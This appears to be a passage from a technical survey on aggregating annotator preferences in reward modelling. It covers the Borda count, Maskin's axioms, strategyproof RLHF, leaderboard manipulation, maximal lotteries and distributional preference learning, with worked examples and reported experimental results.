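These problems are smaller when the hidden context is something other than the annotator's identity. If the hidden context is momentary error, the average is over one person's judgements, so no comparison between people is needed. If it is the criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, developers must still decide how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. When they pool the comparisons, this trade-off depends on how many judgements they collected for each criterion and which responses they included.

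## Is Borda count a good rule for settling disagreement between annotators?

People's preferences don't put their utilities on a common scale, so we can't judge the Borda count only by how close it comes to average utility. Voting theorists also ask whether a rule respects majorities, how much its result depends on which other options are included, and whether voters can gain by lying. By these standards, the Borda count is a defensible way to choose a compromise from a fixed list of distinct options. It is harder to defend in reward modelling, where a language model writes the options and many of them are near-copies.

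### Compromise or majority

In the running example, 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. A is therefore the first choice of 60% and the last choice of the other 40%. Nobody ranks B last, and the Borda count puts it first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

Unlike Copeland's rule, the Borda count takes the size of every majority into account. It also never ranks a response first if that response loses to every other by majority, because such a response has a count below one half and the winner's count is always at least one half. Plurality voting can rank such a response first because it counts only first choices.

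The main objection is that the Borda count can overrule a majority that agrees on its first choice. Suppose that there are m equally common responses. A share s of annotators rank A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. Each annotator in the first group gives A one point more than B, and each of the others gives B m − 1 points more than A. So B wins whenever

s < (m − 1)/m

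With three responses, Borda count can rank another response above one that up to 67% of annotators put first. This limit rises to 90% with ten responses and 99% with a hundred.

One defense of Borda count depends on a place in the ranking being worth about the same to everyone. The defense is that the majority loses little, since with a hundred responses, the 99% get their second choice and the 1% avoid their last. This counts a one-place loss for 99 people as equal to a 99-place loss for one. But with the utilities given earlier for the running example, each of A's supporters loses 7 when the policy gives B instead of A, and the others gain only 3 or 1.

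Halpern and colleagues also report the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. A compromise is easier to defend when a system must give everybody the same answer to a contested political question than when someone asks for a poem.

The rule doesn't measure blandness directly, though. In the running example, C is the least divisive response because it is worth 2 to every annotator, yet it comes last. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the winner is acceptable to everyone. It can find a compromise only if the candidates include one. With only two responses, it is the same as majority rule, so in the Pell Grant example it picks the response that is worse for the students who need the grant.

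### Maskin's defence

The Borda count's dependence on other candidates violates a well-known condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in the early 1950s. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet this condition and also

- produce a ranking whatever the voters' preferences are
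- respect unanimous preferences
- avoid making one voter a dictator

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that the independence condition is too strong. Its main purpose is to prevent vote splitting. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second, and Rubio third; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, Trump wins under plurality voting with 40% because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

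Maskin's next example also violates the condition, but without vote splitting. Voters give 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third:

| | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of voters | X, Z, Y | X, Y, Z |
| 55% of voters | Y, X, Z | Y, X, Z |
| Points for X, per 100 voters | 245 | 245 |
| Points for Y, per 100 voters | 210 | 255 |
| Winner | X | Y |

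Nobody changes their mind about X and Y, but the winner changes because the first group moves Z. Maskin considers this reasonable. In the first election, the voters in this group place Z between X and Y, which suggests they see a large difference between X and Y. In the second, they put Z below both, so the difference is probably smaller.

The inference assumes only that an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three options, and so considers all arrangements equally likely. Suppose a voter's three utilities are 10, 7 and 1. X and Y differ by 9 if Z is in the middle, by 6 if Z is at the top, and by 3 if Z is at the bottom. For any other three utilities, the difference is also largest when Z is in the middle, so the expected difference is largest when Z lies between X and Y. If the observer also assumes that utilities are spread evenly over some range, the expected difference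 is proportional to the number of places separating the two options, which is how the Borda count treats it.

Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. The collective ranking of X and Y must stay the same if each voter ranks the two in the same order as before and also places the same number of other options between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with six others:

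- it produces a ranking for every set of preferences
- it treats all voters alike
- it treats all options alike
- moving X up relative to Y in some voters' rankings never hurts X, and breaks a tie in its favour
- if separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first when the groups are combined
- the result changes continuously with the shares of voters, so it can't jump from X ahead to Y ahead without passing through a tie

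Almost every rule in use meets these six, so the weakened condition does most of the work of singling out the Borda count.

A special case shows how the proof works. Suppose every voter has the ranking XYZ, YZX or ZXY. If each ranking has a third of the voters, all three options must tie by symmetry. Voters with XYZ or ZXY place X directly above Y, so by the weakened condition, moving voters between those two groups can't affect the result between X and Y. That result therefore depends only on the share of voters with YZX. X and Y tie when this share is one third, and X leads when it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result, because each YZX voter gives Y a two-point lead over X and every other voter gives X a one-point lead over Y.

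The theorem assumes that voters rank all the options without ties and that there is a continuum of voters, an idealisation of a very large electorate. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite electorates by requiring that small changes in preferences don't affect the result too much. The theorem also needs the condition on combining groups, because other rules qualify without it. Maskin credits one such rule, for three options, to Gabriel Gendler, who takes up the subject in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024). The theorem covers rules that produce a complete ranking, and Maskin leaves open whether a similar result holds in general for rules that only choose a winner.

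A more basic problem is that Arrow's condition can be weakened in other ways. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, propose a different weakening and show that, with five common conditions, it leads to Split Cycle, a method that drops the narrowest majority in each cycle and keeps the others. The running example has no cycle, so A defeats both other responses. The two theorems support different winners. Choosing between them means deciding whether the number of options between A and B should count as evidence of how much people care.

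For reward models, that evidence is doubtful. If Z is a paraphrase of Y, ranking Z between X and Y is little evidence of how far apart X and Y are. Maskin's observer can't tell the options apart, but a developer can read the responses and see which are paraphrases. The number of responses between two others also depends on what the language model happened to write, as in the earlier examples with extra copies of B.

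Maskin's weaker condition also prevents only a narrow kind of spoiler. He treats an absent candidate as one whom everybody ranks last. If every annotator in the running example ranked C last, A would have a Borda count of 0.70 and B 0.63. B has the higher count in the example only because 30% of annotators rank C below B and above A. Maskin would say this ranking gives information about how strongly they prefer B, while a critic would object that adding C changes the winner even though C had no chance of winning.

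### Rules that need only win probabilities

A developer who prefers another rule may not need new data. Halpern and colleagues point out that voting theorists use the term "C2" for rules that depend only on how many voters prefer each option to each other option. A developer can apply these rules using only the win probabilities p(a,b). Plurality voting, however, requires each annotator's first choice, which pooled comparisons don't reveal.

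Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only positional scoring rule of this kind. A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. Their proof compares two pairs of annotators:

| | One annotator | The other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| Second pair | A, B, C | C, B, A |

Within each pair, the annotators disagree about every comparison, so all the win probabilities are 50% in both cases. Now let first, second and third place earn s₁, s₂ and s₃ points. In the first pair, A gets 2s₂, while B and C each get s₁ + s₃. In the second pair, B gets 2s₂, while A and C each get s₁ + s₃. A rule that uses only win probabilities must give the same ranking in both cases, which is possible only if

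2s₂ = s₁ + s₃

Second place must therefore get exactly halfway between the points for first and third. With more than three responses, the two annotators can agree on the positions of all but three neighbouring responses, so the same argument applies to any three neighbouring places. The points must be evenly spaced, which makes the rule a Borda count.

Many rules that don't award points by position also qualify. Copeland's rule does because it depends only on which win probabilities are above one half. Kemeny's rule and the maximin rule also qualify. In its usual form, the maximin rule scores each response by its lowest win probability against any other. In the running example, the scores are 60% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C, so A comes first, as it does under the other two rules.

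Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore suggest separating two steps that the BTL loss combines. A developer could first train a model to predict which of two responses an annotator would prefer, and then choose a voting rule to apply to its predictions. A standard reward model can't replace this predictor because it always predicts that the response with the higher score will win more often, so applying Copeland's rule to its predictions reproduces the Borda order. However, the pairwise predictor takes more computation. Ranking 100 responses takes 100 scores from a reward model, but 4,950 predictions from the pairwise predictor, one for each pair.

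### Misreporting by annotators

Annotators who care about the trained model can sometimes gain by giving false answers. In the running example, A's supporters are 60% of annotators, and they can make A win by claiming that C is better than B. If enough of them do this to make up just over 10% of all annotators, B's win probability against C falls from 90% to just under 80%, and its Borda count falls from 0.600 to just under 0.567. A's count stays at 0.567, so A now leads.

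These annotators lie only when comparing B with C, never about A. If all three pairs are equally common, about one false label in every 30 comparisons is enough.

To choose the right lie, A's supporters must know that B is A's main rival and C is not. They also need a rough idea of B's lead and of how others will answer, because the lie can backfire if too many of them tell it. If all of them put C above B, C's count rises to 0.533. B's supporters, who make up 30% of the annotators and prefer C to A, could then respond by putting C first. If just over a third of them did so, C would win, which is the worst result for A's supporters.

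Manipulating a real reward model takes more knowledge than this. Annotators see the text of both responses, so they can recognise the kind of answer they want to promote or demote. But they usually don't know which other responses are in the dataset, and they would have to guess how the reward model would score responses that nobody has judged after training on their false labels.

Annotators can sometimes gain by lying under Borda count, but that isn't a reason to reject Borda count in particular. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, every deterministic voting rule that can choose among three or more options gives some voter a reason to lie in some situation, unless one voter always decides the outcome. Asking annotators for utilities instead of rankings could make things worse, because, as Maskin notes, people then have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two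 options. Under Borda count with two options, lying can only help the option the voter likes less.

### Strategyproof training and its cost

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied whether a training method could remove the incentive to lie. In their model, each of k annotators has a reward that is linear in known features and labels n comparisons, with the usual BTL noise. An annotator can lie by labelling as if they had a different reward. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can increase their own average reward from the trained policy by lying, whatever the others report.

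Two existing methods designed for diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof. Under one of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single dishonest annotator can in the worst case reduce the policy's average utility almost to zero, even though another policy would come close to the highest possible value. In the worst-case example, one annotator strongly disagrees with all the others and gains influence by pretending to care greatly about a feature that nobody cares about. Pessimistic Social Welfare uses a separate reward for each annotator, so the example doesn't show how much damage one person could do to a reward fitted to pooled comparisons.

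A strategyproof method can also greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method can achieve only 1/k of the best average utility, even with unlimited data. They translate training methods into voting rules and use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two responses.

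Following one annotator can leave the group much worse off than a compromise would. In an invented example, each of ten annotators has a personal favourite worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following one annotator means picking their favourite, which has an average utility of 0.1, about a tenth of the compromise's. Always choosing between the same two responses is no better when everyone considers both worthless.

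One alternative to Borda count is approximately strategyproof. It fits a reward to each annotator and takes the median of their weights on each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best average utility under cautious estimates of these medians. Using the median limits the benefit of exaggeration, because an annotator whose weight on a feature is already above the median can't move the median by reporting a higher one.

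The method needs the features to be independently adjustable, so that the policy can include more of one without changing the others. For language, this is a strong assumption. An answer can't easily become more detailed without also becoming longer. Up to logarithmic factors and measures of how well each annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies, the incentive to lie is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features, and the loss of average utility is at most of order

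√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

A median also ignores how strong preferences are. If 80% of annotators slightly dislike a feature and 20% need it badly, the median weight is negative even when the average is positive. The method can therefore approach the best average utility only if preferences aren't lopsided in this way. It also requires a record of who made each judgement.

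### Choosing which candidates to enter

Manipulators can also change the list of candidates. In the running example, A's supporters wouldn't need to lie if they could add two copies of B.

Annotators rarely choose which responses they compare, but developers competing on public leaderboards decide which models to submit. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice can change a model's rank, using more than 100,000 public votes from LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena. For each of 55 language models, they looked for another model whose copies would help it most, added as many as ten copies of that other model, and refitted the BTL model. Most models gained between one and seven places, and the largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

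These figures may overstate what a developer could achieve. To simulate a new entry, Fleisig and colleagues copied the results of whichever existing model helped most, including any lucky wins and losses. A real entrant would get new votes. If there were enough votes and they all followed one BTL model, extra entrants wouldn't change the order of the others. The gains must therefore come partly from chance and partly from patterns in the votes that the BTL model can't represent.

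Other forms of manipulation were at least as effective in the same simulations. With up to 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the dataset, a model could rise by as many as 20 places. A simpler strategy raised models by up to 15 places. Voters choose the favoured model whenever it appears and otherwise choose the weaker of the two, which is the same kind of lie as putting C above B. Voters don't see the models' names, but Fleisig and colleagues could identify open-weight models with a precision above 80%.

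Voters can also raise a model's rank by choosing prompts that suit it, even if they vote honestly. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. Combining this with extra entries raised one model by 45 places.

To defend against strategic entry, Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving less weight to wins by models that do badly overall. In the full version, modelled on a voting rule used in Nauru, a win by the model ranked r has weight 1/r. This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the incentive for strategic entry remains.

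Fleisig and colleagues didn't test any of this on a live leaderboard. They expect the number of false votes or extra prompts needed to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so LMArena's main text leaderboard, with over 5 million votes, would be much harder to move. They also cite the political scientist Benjamin Reilly, who documented strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, a Pacific island country that uses the Borda count for some elections.

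### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When majorities form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them. A system can instead pick a response at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat on average. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, and computing it requires only the win probabilities.

Define the margin of a over b as

M(a,b) = p(a,b) − p(b,a)

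A maximal lottery is defined using a game in which two players each choose a response, either directly or at random. The first player's payoff is the margin of their response over the other player's. The lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing responses that gives the first player an expected payoff of at least zero, whatever the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Halpern and colleagues note that a maximal lottery always exists and is usually unique.

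Suppose that 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle:

- A beats B in 65% of judgements, a margin of 0.3
- B beats C in 75%, a margin of 0.5
- C beats A in 60%, a margin of 0.2

Let q(A), q(B) and q(C) be the probabilities in the lottery. In a cycle like this one, the lottery uses all three responses, and its expected payoff is exactly zero against each of them:

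against A: 0.2 × q(C) − 0.3 × q(B) = 0

against B: 0.3 × q(A) − 0.5 × q(C) = 0

against C: 0.5 × q(B) − 0.2 × q(A) = 0

The probabilities must also add up to 1, so the solution is 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. The Borda count puts B first, with 0.533 against 0.517 for A and 0.450 for C, while the lottery chooses B least often. B's large margin over C raises its Borda count, but it also means that a small probability of B in the lottery is enough to make up for A's losses to C.

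Nash learning from human feedback extends the idea to language models. Halpern and colleagues explain that each player now chooses a policy, and a policy's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its response to the other policy's, averaged over prompts. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest payoff against its toughest opponent. This policy wins at least half the time against any other, because a player could always win half the time by copying the opponent's policy.

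For one prompt and a short list of responses, the solution without a KL penalty is a maximal lottery, which a linear program can find. For open-ended text, developers train the policy against versions of itself produced during training. They use a model that predicts the winner of each pair, so they don't have to compress the comparisons into one score per response. They also add a KL penalty for each player, which makes the solution unique. Gölz and colleagues showed that this approach achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for the data it uses.

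In return, the method loses the Borda count's tendency to favor compromise. In the running example, A is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always picks A, even though 40% of annotators like it least. With only two responses, a response that never appears at 49% support always appears at 51%, unless a KL penalty makes the change more gradual.

Randomness also has drawbacks. In the example with a cycle, people who ask the same question can get different answers, and half of them get A, although 60% of annotators prefer C to A. The method doesn't produce a reward score either, so developers need another way to filter or sort responses.

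Annotators can still gain by lying. In the same example, the 35% who rank the responses B, C, A like A least, but the lottery gives A half the time. Suppose annotators making up 10 of those 35 percentage points falsely report that they prefer C to B. The margin of B over C falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the lottery becomes 37.5% A, 25% B and 37.5% C, which makes their favorite, B, more likely and A less likely.

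The lottery handles exact copies better than the Borda count does. A response and its copy share the probability that the response had alone, and the other probabilities stay the same. But Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose A beats B in 50.1% of judgements, so the lottery always gives A. Suppose we then add a paraphrase that annotators can barely distinguish from A, which beats A in 50.1% of judgements but loses to B in 50.1%. The three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a probability of one third, and B's probability rises from zero. The result would be the same if all three majorities were 50.001%.

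## Can a distributional reward model reveal hidden disagreement?

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of scores, which should be wide when annotators disagree about it. A single score can hide that disagreement, because a response that everyone finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half of them love and half hate. Using a different voting rule can change which response wins, but it doesn't reveal which responses annotators disagree about. On human data, distributional models detect disagreement somewhat better than chance, but comparisons alone often don't determine how wide the range should be.

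### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning (DPL), introduced by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is designed to estimate how the utility u(a,z) of a response a varies with the hidden context z. If annotators disagree, the estimated range of utilities should stay wide even with unlimited data, unlike uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons.

In the mean-and-variance form, the model has two outputs for each response, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and the score follows a normal distribution with these values. To predict a comparison, the model treats the scores of a and b as independent draws, and the higher one wins. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, so

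probability that a beats b = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss on a judgement that prefers a to b is the negative logarithm of this probability. If all the standard deviations are equal, this is the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

In the categorical form, the model chooses from a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each one a probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues use ten scores from 0 to 1. Write P(i|a) for the probability that response a gets the i-th score. The loss on a judgement that prefers a to b is then

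−log of the sum over all i and j of P(i|a) × P(j|b) × w(i,j)

where w(i,j) is 1 if the i-th score is higher than the j-th, 1/2 if they are the same, and 0 otherwise. This form can give a response a distribution with two peaks, such as 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A normal distribution has only one peak.

As an example of the mean-and-variance form, suppose response a has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and response b has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The means differ by 0.5, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(1.5² + 0.2²) = 1.51, so a wins Φ(0.33) = 63% of comparisons. The loss is 0.46 on a judgement that prefers a and 0.99 on one that prefers b.

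### Ranking by the mean or by a low quantile

Ranking these two responses by their means puts a first. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest using a low quantile instead, to avoid responses that do very badly in some contexts. The 1% quantile is the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, it is μ − 2.33σ, which gives −2.49 for a and 0.03 for b, so b comes first. Response b leads at every quantile below about 35%.

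The means don't generally follow the Borda order. The mean-and-variance model always predicts that the response with the higher mean will win a majority, so if it fits every win probability, its means give the majority ranking. (If the majorities form a cycle, it can't fit them all.) In the running example, A beats B in 60% of judgements, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. These values come close to reproducing the data:

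| Response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | −0.018 | 0.01 |

The predictions are 60%, 61% and 90%. They get closer to the data if the standard deviations of B and C shrink further, along with the gap between their means. The model gives A the highest mean and, correctly, the widest range. A also has the highest average utility.

However, A comes last by the 1% quantile. This part of the ranking matches the utilities behind the example, where 40% of annotators get 0 from A, while everybody gets at least 1 from B and exactly 2 from C. A perfect estimate of the 1% quantile would put C first, although C has the lowest average utility of the three. A developer might accept this when a bad response could seriously harm a few people, but it makes less sense when the disagreement is about taste.

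### The experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL in 2023 on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, a model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent requests and most in the harmlessness half were meant to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it judged by the same criterion as they did, so the labels also contained a lot of noise.

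The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model of that time, as a standard reward model and as both forms of DPL. To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they adapted r², a statistic from regression:

r² = V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of the mean scores across responses and S is the average variance within a response's own distribution. An r² near 1 means that most of the variation in scores is between responses, and an r² near 0 means that most of it is within them. The results were:

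| Training data | r², mean-and-variance form | r², categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both forms, r² was lowest when the data mixed the two criteria, as expected if DPL detects the conflict. The two columns aren't comparable, because training for the categorical form included a bonus for spreading probability over many scores, which raises the variance within each distribution.

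Noise alone can also lower r². Suppose two responses are equally common and have equal standard deviations. If one wins 90% of judgements, r² is 0.45. If annotators become careless and that response wins only 70%, r² falls to 0.12, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Comparing r² between datasets has another problem. As with BTL scores, adding a constant to all the mean scores for one prompt changes no prediction, but it can change the variance of the means across prompts and therefore change r². The drop in the table is still informative because the models had the same design and similar training, but r² is not an absolute measure of the share of variation due to hidden context.

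The researchers also tested the reward models on 187 pairs of existing chatbot responses to prompts designed to get around safety training. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response, and the researchers counted how often each model scored the unsafe one higher. They measured helpfulness accuracy separately, as the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons where the model's preference matched the human annotator's choice.

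| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
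| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by mean score, both DPL models placed the unsafe response first more often than the standard model did. The improvement came entirely from ranking by the low quantile instead. An unsafe response that answers the question can score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so its distribution should be wide, with a low score at the low quantile.

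The evidence is stronger for the categorical form. The standard model scored the unsafe response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 25 for the categorical form's low quantile. The mean-and-variance form did so in 38, and its nine-pair difference from the standard model could easily be chance. Both risk-averse models were also about 2 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these rewards, so the results don't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

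### More unknowns than equations

The low quantile depends on which response has the larger standard deviation, and two responses don't provide enough data to determine this. In the earlier example, a had a standard deviation of 1.5 and b had 0.2. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the predicted win probability at 63%, because the formula uses only the sum of their squares. But a's 1% quantile rises from −2.49 to 0.53 and b's falls from 0.03 to −2.99, so a now ranks first by this quantile.

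An even split is harder still to interpret. If half the annotators strongly prefer a and half strongly prefer b, the two responses get equal means, and any standard deviations fit the data perfectly. The same happens if all annotators are indifferent and choose at random. So DPL can't tell the most extreme disagreement from indifference when it has only two responses to compare.

More responses help because each one appears in several comparisons. With m responses, the mean-and-variance form has 2m numbers to estimate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every mean or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. That leaves 2m − 2 unknowns, while the data provide m(m − 1)/2 win probabilities.

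| Responses | Win probabilities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 |

Estimating the standard deviations therefore generally requires at least four responses to the same prompt, with every pair compared. Even then, an even split on every pair gives no information about the standard deviations.

Four responses may also be too few in practice, because very different standard deviations can lead to almost the same win probabilities. Here are two invented sets of values for responses A, B, C and D:

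| Response | First set: mean | First set: standard deviation | First set: 1% quantile | Second set: mean | Second set: standard deviation | Second set: 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.71 | −1.40 | 0.27 | 0.81 | −1.61 |
| C | −0.25 | 0.71 | −1.90 | −0.23 | 0.60 | −1.63 |
| D | −0.75 | 0.71 | −2.40 | −0.58 | 0.32 | −1.32 |

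The predicted win probabilities differ by at most 1 percentage point between the two sets. For example, A beats D 93% of the time in the first and 92% in the second. But the 1% quantile ranks D last in the first set and top in the second. Distinguishing the two sets reliably would take thousands of judgements of each pair.

Real datasets rarely have more than a few comparisons per prompt, so a DPL model must rely on patterns across prompts. If answers with risky advice win by wide margins under some prompts and lose unexpectedly under others, the network can learn to give such answers a wide range of scores. This may be why DPL worked at all in the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness. The width of the range then depends on which responses the network treats as similar, and comparisons for a single prompt usually can't show whether that width is right.

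### One annotator produces both scores

DPL also assumes that the two scores in a comparison are independent. In the hidden-context model, they aren't, because the same annotator, with the same standards and mood, judges both responses. If the correlation between the two utilities is ρ, the variance of their difference is

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρ × σ(a) × σ(b)

Distributional preference learning (DPL) leaves out the covariance between the responses' utilities. Suppose everyone values a 1 point more than b, but some annotators are generous and others strict, so each response's utility has a standard deviation of 2 across the population. The utilities are perfectly correlated, and a wins every comparison. To fit these comparisons, DPL shrinks its estimated standard deviations towards zero relative to the gap between the means.

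That's a sensible description of these preferences, since nobody disagrees about which response is better. But the fitted standard deviation doesn't describe how much each response's utility varies across annotators, which DPL sets out to estimate. If the correlation is negative instead, as it can be when one annotator judges helpfulness and another harmlessness, DPL has to overestimate the standard deviations relative to the gap between the means. Siththaranjan and colleagues left open when DPL recovers the true distribution of utilities. Data that mix people's utilities generally can't determine even the averages, for the reason given earlier.

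### Noise and disagreement about values

Even a correctly estimated variance wouldn't show whether annotators make mistakes or have different preferences, because the pooled comparisons can look the same in both cases. Comparing more responses doesn't necessarily help.

The cause of variation in judgements matters for low-quantile scoring. A difficult but correct proof might get inconsistent judgements because many annotators can't follow it, while an easier but incomplete proof might get consistent ones. Ranking by the 1% quantile could penalise the correct proof for the annotators' mistakes. When the variation comes from a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, the same penalty may be what the developer wants. DPL can flag both kinds of response for inspection, but someone has to read them to determine why the scores vary.

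### Tests against individual annotators' judgements

Testing whether a model detects disagreement requires several people's judgements of the same pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets that have these, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. They excluded pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Among the remaining pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

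The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured how often each model agreed with an annotator's preference, and how well it identified the pairs with strong preferences on both sides. The second measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random pair with such disagreement above a random pair without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For a model that gives each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement.

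| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTL, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| BTL, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original DPL loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier for scores from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

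The gap between the scores a BTL model gave two responses was slightly worse than guessing at detecting disagreement. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help. On MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most of them considered a tie, but the gap was no smaller on divisive pairs than on others. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also did worse than guessing on MultiPref, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400.

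The original DPL loss detected disagreement a little better than chance but predicted preferences much less accurately than the standard loss. Something in the training may have caused the lower accuracy, since the same loss was as accurate as the standard one in the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues' revised model matched BTL's accuracy and improved the detection of disagreement. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. These thresholds fix the scale of the scores and let the model distinguish a pair that everyone considers a tie from one that provokes strong preferences on both sides. The researchers also allowed the two scores to be correlated during training, assuming a stronger correlation when more annotators called the pair a tie.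 They made these changes together, so the results don't show how much each one helped.

The classifier did best, but it learned from individual scores for each response, not from comparisons. With an AUROC of 0.648, it still ranks a divisive pair below an ordinary one about 35% of the time. That may be good enough to choose examples for people to inspect, but it is a weak basis for deciding automatically which responses to penalise.

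Zhang and colleagues tried the first of these uses on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They ranked the prompts by how divisive the classifier predicted the answers to be and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the models' answers differed on whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the request was ambiguous. They didn't report these counts for the other prompts, so it isn't clear how much the ranking helped.

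A language model used as a judge also hides disagreement. Given a popular benchmark's instructions, such a judge could call a tie, but it did so little or no more often when annotators disagreed. It picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, compared with 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

### Later distributional models

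Later researchers have mostly looked for more flexible distributions. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimates quantiles directly, which also allows risk-averse scoring. To learn the quantile at level t, quantile regression uses the loss

- t × (y − q) if the observed score y is above the prediction q
- (1 − t) × (q − y) if it is below

For the 1% quantile, predicting 1 point too high gives a loss of 0.99, and predicting 1 point too low gives a loss of 0.01. The average loss is therefore lowest when only 1% of observed scores fall below the prediction. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it requires numerical scores, which comparisons don't provide. If each response has only one rating, the spread reflects both disagreement about a single response and differences between responses that the model can't tell apart.

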